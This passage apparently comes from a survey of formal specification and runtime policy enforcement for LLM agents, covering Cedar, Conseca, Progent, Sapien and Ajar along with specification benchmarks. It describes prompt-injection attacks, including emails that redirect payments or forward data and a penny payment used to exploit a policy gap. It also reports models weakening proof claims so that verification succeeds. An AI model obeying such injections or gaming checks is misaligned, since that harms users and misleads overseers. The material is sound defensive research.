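Mondl and colleagues conclude that the Cedar rules cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-written ones. This may be true, but they don't report how many of the 88 rules the Cedar rules cover. Their appendix lists 29 blocking rules that fired at least once, of which 15 come from the policy text. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the other 14 from the program code of Hong and colleagues' tool server, and nobody could have derived those from the policy alone. One English rule can produce several Cedar rules, so the count of 15 doesn't show how many English rules are covered. The policy's sections on how the agent presents itself, reasons about patients and refuses misuse produced no Cedar rules, because they concern what the agent writes, not which tools it calls.

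The block rates are even harder to interpret. The original tasks are benign, yet Cedar blocked at least 94% of the runs that tried to change a record. A single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked 100%. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate who the patient is and get the user's confirmation before any change. A hospital might well want these rules, but a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, so the replay doesn't show how many tasks a live agent would still have finished. The paper also says that runs that change nothing can't be blocked, but its counts imply that Cedar blocked 94 of the 216 such runs by agents with purpose-built tools on the original tasks.

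Reading the rules one by one is more informative. One of them should ensure that every search for clinical records names a patient. It looks for the text `"patient_id":null` in the call's arguments, so a call with an empty identifier would get past it. Many rules also compare the tool's name with a plain string. If the LLM had misspelled the name in one of these rules, the rule would still have type-checked but never fired. The policy allows whatever no rule forbids, so if the translation misses a rule, the agent may do what that rule was meant to prevent, and no error appears.

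### Valid output and correct output

Checks on form are useful, but they give little evidence that a translation has the right meaning. Planetarium, an older benchmark, tests translation from English into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations on a benchmark of this kind were correct, and that LLMs typically get the syntax right far more often than the meaning.

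Models have improved a good deal since then, but most of the recent evidence concerns program code, not agents. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, the LLM had to write a specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, stating which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. The open models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded on between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile.

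Writing a specification was often harder for GPT-5.3-Codex than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 contest problems for which the model had written a wrong specification, and found that it could solve 153 of them in Python. A model that can do a task may therefore still fail to define it correctly. A shop's refund policy is probably harder to specify than a contest problem, because contest authors try to remove every ambiguity and shops don't edit their policies to that standard.

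Models sometimes change the problem they are given, too. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and Llama, C programs that already contained a claim to prove. They asked the models for the extra annotations that a verifier would need, but some models edited the program or the claim. One model weakened a claim that every element of a list must be zero, allowing some to be one. When Xu and colleagues stopped counting such answers, measured accuracy fell by about 20% on average. On the newer programs, the best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, then succeeded on 15.7% of single attempts.

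Similarly, if an LLM is allowed to revise both an agent's policy and the harness until a proof succeeds, weakening the policy is often the easiest way to get one. Freezing the specification beforehand prevents this, provided the frozen version is correct.

### Why "ensures true" always passes

A program verifier checks that if an input meets a stated precondition, the program's output meets a stated postcondition. In the Java Modeling Language, a notation for such contracts, the keyword `ensures` introduces a postcondition. Every program meets the contract `ensures true`, because `true` holds for any output, so the verifier correctly accepts even an incorrect program under this contract.

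Verifiers often accept inadequate specifications. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes et al., 2026) collected 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications of Java methods. Most came from six LLMs, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the rest came from two older tools that don't use LLMs. Of all the specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both held on most correct executions and rejected most wrong outputs.

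An impossible precondition has the same effect. Houdini, an older tool, starts with a large set of candidate conditions and removes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones remain, and no valid input satisfies them all, which leaves the verifier with nothing to check. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate in the study, 94% on one benchmark, but only 2% of its specifications on that benchmark were good by the measure above.

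For the refund agent, the equivalent of `ensures true` is a policy that allows every trace. Any harness satisfies it, so a model checker will report success even if the agent gives refunds to unverified customers. The policy □(refund_order → verified) is just as empty if the tool is actually called `refund`, because `refund_order` is never true. A policy can also be too strict and forbid every refund. It would pass the same proof, but the shop would notice the error sooner.

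### Testing the specification

Checking the specification against example traces, some that should pass and some that should fail, can reveal such faults. For the refund rule, a manager might approve the trace `verify_identity` (success), `refund` and reject the same two calls in reverse order. Once and Each both give the right answer on these traces, but the faulty version with ◦ wrongly rejects the approved one. To distinguish Once from Each, the manager also has to judge a trace with one check and two refunds.

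Bad examples are as important as good ones for testing a specification. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed all the known-good cases on 76.6% of the Codeforces problems, but only 57.8% when known-bad cases were added. The most effective bad cases came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. These exposed faults in the specifications that the site's official tests missed.

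When nobody has written bad examples, a program can make some by altering good ones. Lahiri describes changing the correct output of a test and counting how often the specification rejects the result. For an agent, the program could delete the identity check from an approved trace, repeat the refund, or raise the amount by a pound. Some alterations are harmless (a trace may still be acceptable without an order lookup), so a person has to check the altered traces that the specification accepts.

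The same idea works on programs. A tester makes small changes to a program and checks whether the verifier still accepts each altered version, or mutant. The specification's score is the share of mutants the verifier rejects. Misu and colleagues tested this on 33 mutants of a method that swaps upper and lower case. A precise specification scored 0.94 rather than 1 because two of the mutants behaved exactly like the original. An empty specification scored 0.09 rather than 0 because the verifier failed on a few mutants for reasons unrelated to the specification. The score ranks specifications fairly well, but it doesn't show which part of a specification to fix.

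Misu and colleagues report separately whether each condition is too strict or too lax, and they show coding agents these scores as they work. On one benchmark, the share of good specifications, judged on tests the agent had not seen, rose from 60% to 75% for Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol. For Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 52% to 62%, but the share that the verifier accepted fell from 86% to 74%, since stronger claims are harder to prove.

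LLM judges are a weaker substitute for such tests. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were demonstrably wrong. This is worrying for the Cedar pipeline, in which an LLM judge is the only automatic check on meaning. Human reviewers also miss errors. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the shared elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had rated "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but it didn't require every shared element to appear in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

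Formal verification therefore still relies on testing to check the specification. A model checker can show that no conversation of any length violates Once, but the evidence that Once is the right formula may be a dozen traces and a manager's opinion.

### Agreement in both directions

The empty list satisfied that specification because the specification captured only half of the requirement. Let I be the set of traces that the shop would accept and F the set that the formula accepts. An exact translation needs F to be contained in I, so that the formula allows only traces the shop would accept, and I to be contained in F, so that the formula forbids none of those traces. The formula and the intent then entail each other.

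Researchers often call these two properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, while Lahiri calls it sound if it accepts all correct behaviour. Readers therefore need to know which definition a paper uses before trusting a high score for either property.

A solver can test whether two formulas entail each other. To check whether Once entails Each, it searches for a trace that satisfies Once and violates Each, and it finds the one with a single check and two refunds. It finds no trace that satisfies Each and violates Once, because Each includes Once. So the formulas aren't equivalent, and Each is stricter.

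But I isn't a formula, because if the shop had a complete formal statement of what it wanted, it wouldn't need a translation. In place of I, benchmark designers pay an expert to write a reference formula, or use test cases as Agarwal and colleagues do, which makes the result an approximation. The shop may not even have a definite I, since nobody there has decided how many refunds one identity check should cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the match between a policy and what its users intended as an open research problem, separate from enforcing the policy.

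A practical compromise is to translate the manual several times independently, perhaps with different LLMs, and have a solver compare the results. For each difference, the solver gives a trace that the translations judge differently, and the manager can be asked whether the trace should be allowed. If the solver finds no differences, the translations may still all be wrong, particularly if the translators learned from similar text and make the same mistakes.

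### How much to formalize

Lahiri argues that closing the gap between what people mean and what programs do should be its own research priority. LLMs now write code faster than anyone can review it, and the code looks plausible even when it is wrong. Like Dantas and colleagues, he sees the lack of specifications as the bottleneck, and calls the work of supplying them intent formalization.

He proposes several levels of formalization rather than translating every document in full. The level that takes the least effort has a user approve a few tests at the points where a request is most likely to be misunderstood. The next level uses contracts that software checks while the program runs, and the one after that uses contracts that a verifier proves hold for all inputs. The last level uses specialized languages from which a compiler generates correct code. A team can stop wherever the extra reliability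 is no longer worth the effort.

There is some evidence that partial specifications are useful. On a collection of real bugs in large Java projects, conditions that LLMs wrote from English descriptions caught about one bug in eight. Lahiri concedes that most results so far come from small, self-contained functions, and that it isn't clear what a postcondition should be for software with side effects and changing state. LLM agents fit that description well, since they are meant to take actions such as sending money and email.

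Even so, the advice fits the refund agent. The shop can formalize the rules on identity, amounts and repeat refunds, where a misreading costs money and the tools supply the facts, and leave friendliness to testing. The manual can also cap every refund at the order's value, but it can't supply a rule for a particular request, because it doesn't record which order the customer wants refunded.

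## Deriving a policy from a single user request

A general-purpose assistant that might read its user's email, move her money and edit her files can't follow a manual written in advance, as a shop's can, because what it should do depends on what she asks. Sending money is right if she says "refund the person who paid me last week" and wrong if she says "summarize my inbox". A fixed rule must either allow payments in both cases, which exposes her money to theft while the assistant summarizes her inbox, or forbid them in both, which makes refunds impossible.

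*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) compares an LLM agent with a phone app. The app's developer knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can check that list against the code. The agent's policy has to be derived from only the user's request, such as "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". A good policy for this request lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a new policy, but by then its context may contain text that strangers wrote. Wiping the context would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

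### One policy for each request

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed having an LLM write a new policy for every request and an ordinary program enforce it. Their system, Conseca, gives the policy-writing LLM the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as the user's list of email addresses. It withholds the emails themselves, so an attacker can't use them to influence the policy. For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may call it, what pattern each argument must match, and why.

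In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids deleting emails and allows sending them only from Alice, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. It would wrongly block a reply titled "Re: server down". The sample rule also searches for a work.com address anywhere in the recipient field, so it would accept `eve@work.com.evil.net`.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried a prototype of Conseca on 20 office tasks. The agent completed 14 on average without a policy, 12 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize her email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where forwarding was arguably what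 the user wanted.

Conseca fixes the policy before the agent starts. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let it change as the agent learns more. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet some condition, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. An LLM writes the first version from the request and may propose a new one after a tool returns information. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an SMT solver checks whether

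A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, whether the proposed policy P′ allows only calls that P already allowed. If so, P′ takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. An injected email may persuade the LLM to add `send_email` to the policy, but the addition can't take effect silently.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every expansion, so the solver's check can't have stopped any of these attacks. The result depended on the LLM proposing few harmful expansions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may lead the update step to relax the rules. When Shi and colleagues tried attacks designed to cause this, the success rate rose only slightly.

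The refund request shows why Progent needs to update its rules during a task. Nobody knows whom to refund until the agent has read the user's transactions. Progent's LLM must then read them too and write a rule that names the person, so anyone who can put text in a transaction can get it read by the LLM that writes the rules. The alternative is to write a rule that refers to the transactions before anyone reads them.

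### A policy for the refund

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy language that can express such rules. Each policy is a regular expression that describes sequences of tool calls instead of the usual patterns of characters. Sapien's generator is an LLM that receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation. It drafts a policy, checks the draft against a list of common faults, and corrects it.

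A policy for "refund the person who paid me last week" might look like this, with the Python code simplified:

```
list_transactions@seen .
send_money(to=PREDICATE(paid_me), amount=PREDICATE(was_paid))

def last_week():
    return [t for t in seen.result if t.incoming and t.days_ago <= 7]

def paid_me(person):
    return person in [t.sender for t in last_week()]

def was_paid(amount):
    return amount in [t.amount for t in last_week()]
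```

The dot means "then", and `@seen` stores the call and its result under the name `seen`. The two predicates are ordinary functions that check the proposed recipient and amount against the stored transactions.

Sapien compiles the expression into an automaton, a small state machine like the monitor for the shop's first rule. The automaton has three states: nothing read, transactions read, and refund made. Suppose Ann paid the user £40 on Tuesday, nobody else paid the user that week, and an attacker called Eve controls the agent from the start.

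| Proposed call | State before the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `send_money(Eve, 900)` | Nothing read | Refused, because the agent must list the transactions first |
| `list_transactions()` | Nothing read | Allowed, and Sapien stores the result |
| `send_money(Eve, 900)` | Transactions read | Refused, because Eve did not pay the user last week |
| `send_money(Ann, 40)` | Transactions read | Allowed |
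| `send_money(Ann, 40)` | Refund made | Refused, because the policy contains no further calls |

When Sapien refuses a call, it tells the agent which check failed, so an honest agent can correct itself.

The policy still doesn't tie the recipient to the amount, because each predicate in Sapien's grammar receives only the value of its own argument. If Bob paid the user £900 last week, the policy would allow a £900 "refund" to Ann. Eve could exploit this by sending the user a penny, which puts her on the list of last week's payers, and then making the agent send her Bob's £900. One repair is to make both predicates fail unless exactly one payment arrived that week. Eve's penny would then block the refund until the user named the intended recipient.

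The policy may also be too strict, because it allows the agent to list the transactions only once. If the bank returns them a page at a time, the agent may never reach Ann's payment. Replacing `list_transactions` with `list_transactions+`, where `+` means "one or more times", would fix this, provided the predicates searched all the pages.

### Tasks that are harder to write down

The language also has operators for choosing between sequences and for interleaving them. Suppose the user asks the agent to forward Acme's invoice and reply to Bob's question. The agent may do these in either order, and each requires searching the inbox first. The first search could be for either task, so Sapien tracks both possibilities. When the agent later forwards an email, Sapien discards any possibility in which the matching search didn't find Acme's invoice.

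For some requests, the generator can't write a full policy in advance. Given "do the tasks on my TODO list", it can only write a rule for fetching the list and leave a gap after that rule. Once the agent has fetched the list, the generator writes a policy for the tasks on it, and Sapien inserts that policy into the gap.

Other requirements need judgement about language. If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of some notes, a predicate can ask an LLM whether the email faithfully summarizes them. This LLM receives only the notes and the email. An attacker might fool it, but the agent still couldn't email anyone except Alice, because ordinary code checks the recipient.

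### Assuming the attacker controls the agent

An attack success rate depends on the agent as well as on the defence. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) illustrates this with an AgentDojo task in which the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's monthly rent payment. An injection in the notice tells the agent to use the same tool to redirect the user's Spotify subscription payment to the attacker. If the LLM ignores the injection, it never proposes the harmful change, and the attack fails even if the defence would have allowed that change, in which case a more persuasive injection might succeed.

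Ajar therefore offers the defence calls that the agent never proposed. It scores the answers by

leakage = weight of unneeded calls allowed / weight of unneeded calls offered

Reading the wrong file has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment has a weight of 27. A defence that blocked nine wrong-file reads but allowed one irreversible payment would have a leakage of 75%, because the payment accounts for 27 of the total weight of 36. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including Progent. Two had almost the same leakage, although the completion rate for ordinary tasks was 37 percentage points higher with one than with the other.

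Ajar tests one call at a time, at points along a correct solution to the task. Tiffany and colleagues check more broadly whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They assume that the attacker has complete control of the agent and can fool every LLM that reads untrusted text. If untrusted text could influence part of a policy written during the task, they treat that part as allowing everything. They trust the policy generator only when its input contains no untrusted text.

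For each pair of task and attacker's goal, they first check whether the policy forbids a tool the attack needs. If it does, the attack fails. Otherwise, they try the benchmark's own attack, if there is one, and have an LLM search for another sequence that the policy allows. If neither works, they judge the case by hand. A failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists, so the results are weaker than those of a model checker's exhaustive search would be.

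They used 949 pairings from AgentDojo and 212 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with over 600 tools. Toolathlon has no attacks, so they wrote attack goals that misuse the tools each task needs. They compared against an allowlist, which an LLM also writes for each request but which names only the permitted tools. With no policy, a fully hijacked agent can do anything, so the corresponding figure is 0% throughout.

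| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon sample, allowlist | Toolathlon sample, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

Each percentage is the share of attacks ruled out. The Toolathlon sample has only 40 attacks per model, so each Toolathlon figure for Sapien is uncertain by more than ten points either way. On all 212 attacks, which Tiffany and colleagues ran only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the allowlist 32.4%.

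Progent's attack success rate of 1% doesn't mean it is safer than Sapien, which leaves 5% to 7% of AgentDojo attacks possible. In Shi and colleagues' tests of Progent, about 60% of attacks failed without any defence because the agent didn't carry them out. Tiffany and colleagues count an attack as possible under Sapien whether or not the agent would carry it out. Their method covers many ways of reaching each goal, but the list of goals is finite, and a red team might think of others.

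The policies had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. Depending on the model, it completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, its success rate was within 4% of the unconstrained agent's. On the 20-task sample, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without.

The larger drawback was the added time. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy, and Sapien spent most of the extra time writing the policy. On Toolathlon, the agent often needed fewer steps, perhaps because the policy also served as a plan, but the average time still rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

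### Attacks inside permitted calls

Most attacks that Sapien allowed used calls the task needed. In one Toolathlon task, the agent writes a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection into "strong hire". The agent must be able to write the file, and no simple check on a filename or recipient can detect a false summary. Attacks that depended on the meaning of text, including instructions the user had told the agent to follow, made up 82% of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon.

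One attack goal in AgentDojo, which accounts for 36% of the successful attacks there, is only to make the agent output a particular sentence. This involves no tool call, so a policy on tool calls can't prevent it.

Another 16% of the remaining AgentDojo attacks used read-only tools, which Sapien often leaves unrestricted because it can't predict what the agent will need to look up. Reading can still do harm, for example when visiting a web address sends information to the site's owner.

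### Can one LLM write the rules for another?

Tiffany and colleagues argue that an LLM generating a policy has an easier job than the agent the policy constrains. The generator reads no emails or web pages, so an attacker can't plant instructions for it there, and it translates one request instead of making dozens of decisions in a changing environment. They are answering an objection they raise themselves, that if the agent is unreliable enough to need a policy, there is little reason to trust a similar model to write it.

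This is a good reply to the worry about prompt injection if the tool documentation is trustworthy, which Sapien assumes. But Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents increasingly take tool descriptions from outside sources, and these descriptions affect what the agent does. A malicious description could influence the generator before the task begins.

The TODO list again lets fetched text influence the policy, and more directly, because the generator reads the page before writing the rest of the policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the task to the page, so its text has the same standing as the user's own request. This argument works for a list only the user can edit, though it is less convincing for a shared document, where she may have meant to delegate to a colleague but not to everyone who can comment.

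Isolation also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. In Sapien's tests, the same model wrote the policy and ran the agent. If the model misunderstands "the person who paid me" when writing the policy, it may make the same mistake when running the agent, and the policy will then permit the wrong payment. The objection is therefore fairly strong when applied to errors, though weak when applied to attackers.

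### When the request is the problem

A generator can translate a request too loosely or too strictly. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), frontier models that have to infer permissions in advance both withhold access that a task needs and grant access that it doesn't. In about one in six of the remaining Toolathlon attacks, Sapien could have expressed a tighter policy than the one the generator wrote. For instance, the policy might restrict which folder the agent could write to but not which file.

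A policy that is too strict can make a legitimate task fail. In one case, the user asked about the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so the predicate rejected the right hotel. Across all four models, Sapien blocked at least one call in 20 AgentDojo runs, 11 of which failed.

Vague requests are harder, because there may be no correct translation. If the user says "reply to Bob" and two Bobs have written to her, Sapien allows a reply to either, so an attacker can steer the agent to the wrong one. A request like "handle my inbox" permits almost anything. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a stricter system that blocks an underspecified task or asks the user to authorize it. The agent can avoid the question by first replacing "the person who paid me last week" with a name such as Ann, but it has to pick the right person.

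Even a clear request may not determine a single policy. For example, to find out who made a payment last week, an agent could read the bank's transaction list or the receipts in the user's email. Either permission is enough, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that choosing between such minimal policies is a security decision for which there is no standard rule, and that privilege scales often don't show how the policies differ. Microsoft's scale assigns the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses at which a service accepts requests) and one that reaches 355.

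A loose policy can do harm even without an attacker, because agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool available. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave agents six tools for each task. All six could do the job, but three had needlessly broad powers. Labelling each tool's power and telling the agent to prefer weaker tools raised the share of tasks completed without a risky tool, in the best case from 18.8% to 51.1%.

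Finally, the user may ask for the wrong thing. If she tells the agent to delete the wrong file, a policy that perfectly translates her request permits the deletion. Sapien does not check for such mistakes. Tiffany and colleagues suggest a separate confirmation step for actions that are hard to undo.

### Approval and templates

Asking the user for confirmation could also catch vague and mistranslated requests. A system might show her the policy before the agent starts, or ask her only about particular actions. *MasDrift* (2026) does the second, with policies that can allow an action, deny it or require confirmation. For the refund, asking just before the payment is more useful. Before the agent reads the transactions, the user can only approve a payment to "somebody who paid you last week". Afterwards, the system can ask "Send £40 to Ann?", which she can answer without reading a policy.

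How much approval helps depends on whether people pay attention. In Shi and colleagues' tests, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but they assumed a user with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious address. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the burden was low. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect policies tailored to the request to tire users less than ordinary permission prompts, but they didn't measure this. Software can handle some of the approvals, but it introduces new mistakes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* cites a classifier from Anthropic that reduces the number of prompts but missed 17% of 52 actions selected as examples of an agent overstepping its task.

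A template avoids most of these questions by having someone approve a type of task in advance. The shop could write one refund policy that has a blank for the order number and applies the shop's rules on identity, amounts and repeat refunds to that order. An LLM would then only choose the template and fill in the blank. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest storing policies for common situations, and Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing templates to save time, but neither paper tests the idea.

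Templates also let the shop set the limits, so that a customer's request only selects the order. Sapien trusts the person making the request, which is reasonable when she is spending her own money. But a customer seeking a refund is asking for the shop's money, and an accurate policy for "refund me £900 for my kettle" would authorize a theft. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the user's authority from that of the organization running the agent, which may forbid what the user asks. Progent supports this separation with fixed rules that a policy derived from a request can't override.

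A small shop probably needs a few dozen templates, and a lawyer or a model checker could examine each one once. A personal assistant gets too many kinds of request for templates to cover them all, so it would still need generated policies for the unusual ones, with confirmation before it sends money. It is hard for the shop to know which templates to write, but its records of past conversations are an obvious source.

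## Inferring a specification from recorded runs and human choices

The shop has records of thousands of past conversations. The agent handled some, and human clerks handled the rest. If a program could work out the shop's rules from these records, nobody would have to write the rules by hand. Researchers have tried this for ordinary software for decades, with more success than with agents.

### Likely invariants and mined protocols

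An invariant is a property that is always true at a given point in a program, such as "the refund is never negative". *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that finds candidate invariants from a program's runs. Daikon records the values of the program's variables during a set of tests and checks them against a list of possible properties, for example that a variable is constant, is never zero, stays within a range, or is a linear function of another variable. It discards any property that a recorded value contradicts and reports those that remain after enough tests.

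These invariants are only "likely". If every refund in the shop's records was between £5 and £80, and none exceeded the order's value, Daikon could report both facts. The limit at the order's value is the shop's rule, but the range only reflects what customers happened to return. Enforcing the range as a specification would block a refund for a £90 toaster.

*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodik and Larus, 2002) describes a tool that infers rules about the order of events. It records how a program interacts with other software and summarizes the frequent patterns as state machines, which a programmer then examines and corrects. Ammons and colleagues assumed that a working program has few enough bugs that its usual behaviour suggests the correct protocol. *Specification Mining*, a summary of the project, describes this as taking a "vote" on what programs commonly do. The mined rules led the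 researchers to serious bugs in the programs they studied.

### Contracts derived from code

If the source code is available, an analyst can derive a specification without running anything. Weakest-precondition analysis, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in the 1970s, starts from a condition that should hold after a piece of code. It then works backwards, one instruction at a time, to the least demanding condition that must hold before it. Suppose the refund code contains the instruction

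refunded := refunded + amount

and the shop wants refunded ≤ value afterwards. The analysis replaces "refunded" in that condition with "refunded + amount", which gives

refunded + amount ≤ value

The code must check this before it adds the refund to the total. The result covers every possible amount, including untested ones.

In *Hybrid Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference*, Grieskamp, Zhang and Kashyap (2026) used this method to write contracts for functions that had none. The functions are in Move, a language for blockchain programs that hold and transfer digital money. One example function moves an amount from one balance to another. The analysis derives that the function stops with an error if either account is missing, if the payer has too little money, or if the recipient's new balance would be too large to store. It also derives that nothing changes if the payer and the recipient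 are the same account, a case a person writing the contract could easily forget.

Loops are harder because the number of times the analysis must go back through them is unknown. The analysis needs a loop invariant, a claim that stays true on every pass, and no known method finds one for every loop. Grieskamp and colleagues had an LLM agent propose the invariants and a verifier check them.

Grieskamp and colleagues tested 26 functions, half of which had loops that needed an invariant. The agent worked with and without the backward analysis, using either Sol 5.6 or the cheaper Terra 5.6. They scored each contract on six mutants of its function that they hid from the agent, and counted the contract as complete only if the verifier rejected all six.

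Without the analysis, the LLMs Sol 5.6 and Terra 5.6 wrote complete contracts in 103 and 97 of 104 runs, respectively. With it, each model did so in 97 or 98 of 104 runs in each of two set-ups, so the analysis didn't make the contracts more complete. Its main benefit was a lower cost for functions without loops. It derived the whole contract for these, which cut the cost to between 36% and 60% of that of the LLM alone. For functions with loops it raised the cost by 9% to 22%, partly because the LLM had to keep rereading the analysis's long output.

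All 624 contracts passed verification, but in 25 cases a mutant also satisfied the contract. Thirteen of these cases involved a function that rearranges a list. The contracts didn't require the result to contain the same elements as the input, so a version that overwrote an element instead of swapping it also passed. In another 11 cases, the agent had accepted a contract from the backward analysis as soon as it passed verification.

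A more basic problem with deriving a contract from code is that the code may be wrong. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, warn that a contract inferred from a function alone can encode a bug as intended behaviour. If the shop's code mistakenly allows refunds up to the price plus postage, the derived contract will allow them too, so the code will satisfy it despite the bug.

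Sun and colleagues' system therefore also analyzes the code that calls the function. In one example, a function reads four bytes of memory without checking that they exist. An LLM proposes the precondition that the function receives a non-null address, and a model checker finds an input that meets this condition but makes the function read past the end of the data. No caller in the project can produce that input, so the LLM proposes a stricter precondition, that the address points to four readable bytes, and the model checker confirms that the function is safe under it. A program outside the project could still call the function with too few bytes. Whether that would be a security bug depends partly on what the function's developers intended.

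### Why LLMs are different

The shop can use these methods on its harness and tools, but not on the LLM. Backward analysis works on the refund code because the code's variables stand for things the shop cares about, such as the amount. An analyst could in principle also work backwards through the exact calculation defined by an LLM's weights, but the result would be a condition on billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody knows which of them, if any, represent a customer having passed an identity check. The calculation also produces only next-token probabilities, so no line of code specifies when the LLM will request a refund.

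An analyst therefore has to infer the agent's habits from the outside, by looking at its traces.

### Building an automaton from traces

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, a paper from August 2026, describe a simple way to do this:

1. Reduce each message to an activity, such as the name of the tool it calls. `refund(1182, 40)` becomes just "refund", so the order number and the amount disappear.
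2. Put all the activity sequences into a prefix tree, where two sequences share a path until they first differ.
3. Merge all the points in the tree that come right after the same activity. For example, every point that follows a lookup becomes part of a single "lookup" state.
4. Drop any transition that occurred only once in the records, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The result is an automaton with a starting state and one state per activity. It is equivalent to a list of which activities may directly follow each activity.

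Cho and colleagues applied this to twelve public datasets covering coding, web browsing, phone and desktop use, customer service and other tasks. The datasets had between 184 and 8,337 traces and between 6 and 42 activities, so the automata had between 7 and 43 states. They set aside a fifth of the traces for testing and measured replay fitness, the share of a trace's steps that the automaton can follow. Average fitness was at least 0.997 on every dataset. On the datasets tested, the automata also rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled real sequences, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

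The automata also seem to depend more on the tools and tasks than on the LLM. On the three τ²-bench suites, an automaton built from one LLM's traces could follow between 96% and 99% of another LLM's steps on average. All four LLMs were from 2025 or earlier, and none was under attack.

Cho and colleagues then used the automata to predict which runs would fail. They trained a classifier on features such as how often a run visited each state, how many errors it met there, and how unusual its transitions were. They evaluated it with AUROC, the probability that it gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The classifier scored between 0.70 and 0.94 on nine datasets, including 0.89 on the one whose runs are labeled safe or unsafe.

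But replay fitness alone scored about 0.5, meaning that failed runs fitted the automaton as well as successful ones. On τ²-bench, automata built separately from successes and failures had the same structure. The automaton provides useful features for a classifier, but it would be a poor specification, because its accepting a run is almost no evidence that the run went well.

A simple monitor that flagged coding runs about a third of the way through was only slightly more precise than flagging every run. Of the runs it flagged, 86% went on to fail, compared with 84% of all runs in the dataset.

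### How many traces are enough?

Cho and colleagues also calculate how many traces are needed to see every transition. Suppose the agent's behaviour includes r different transitions, and each appears in a random trace with probability at least p. The chance that N independent traces all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−Np). The chance that they miss at least one of the r transitions is therefore at most r·e^(−Np). To keep this below δ, we need

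N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

For a coding agent with r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693. So 693 traces have at least a 95% chance of including every transition.

This calculation leaves out the last step of the construction, which drops most transitions that occur only once. We would need roughly 920 traces to have the same chance of seeing each transition in at least two of them. Real traces also aren't fully independent, and Cho and colleagues found that this raises the number needed by about 11% on average.

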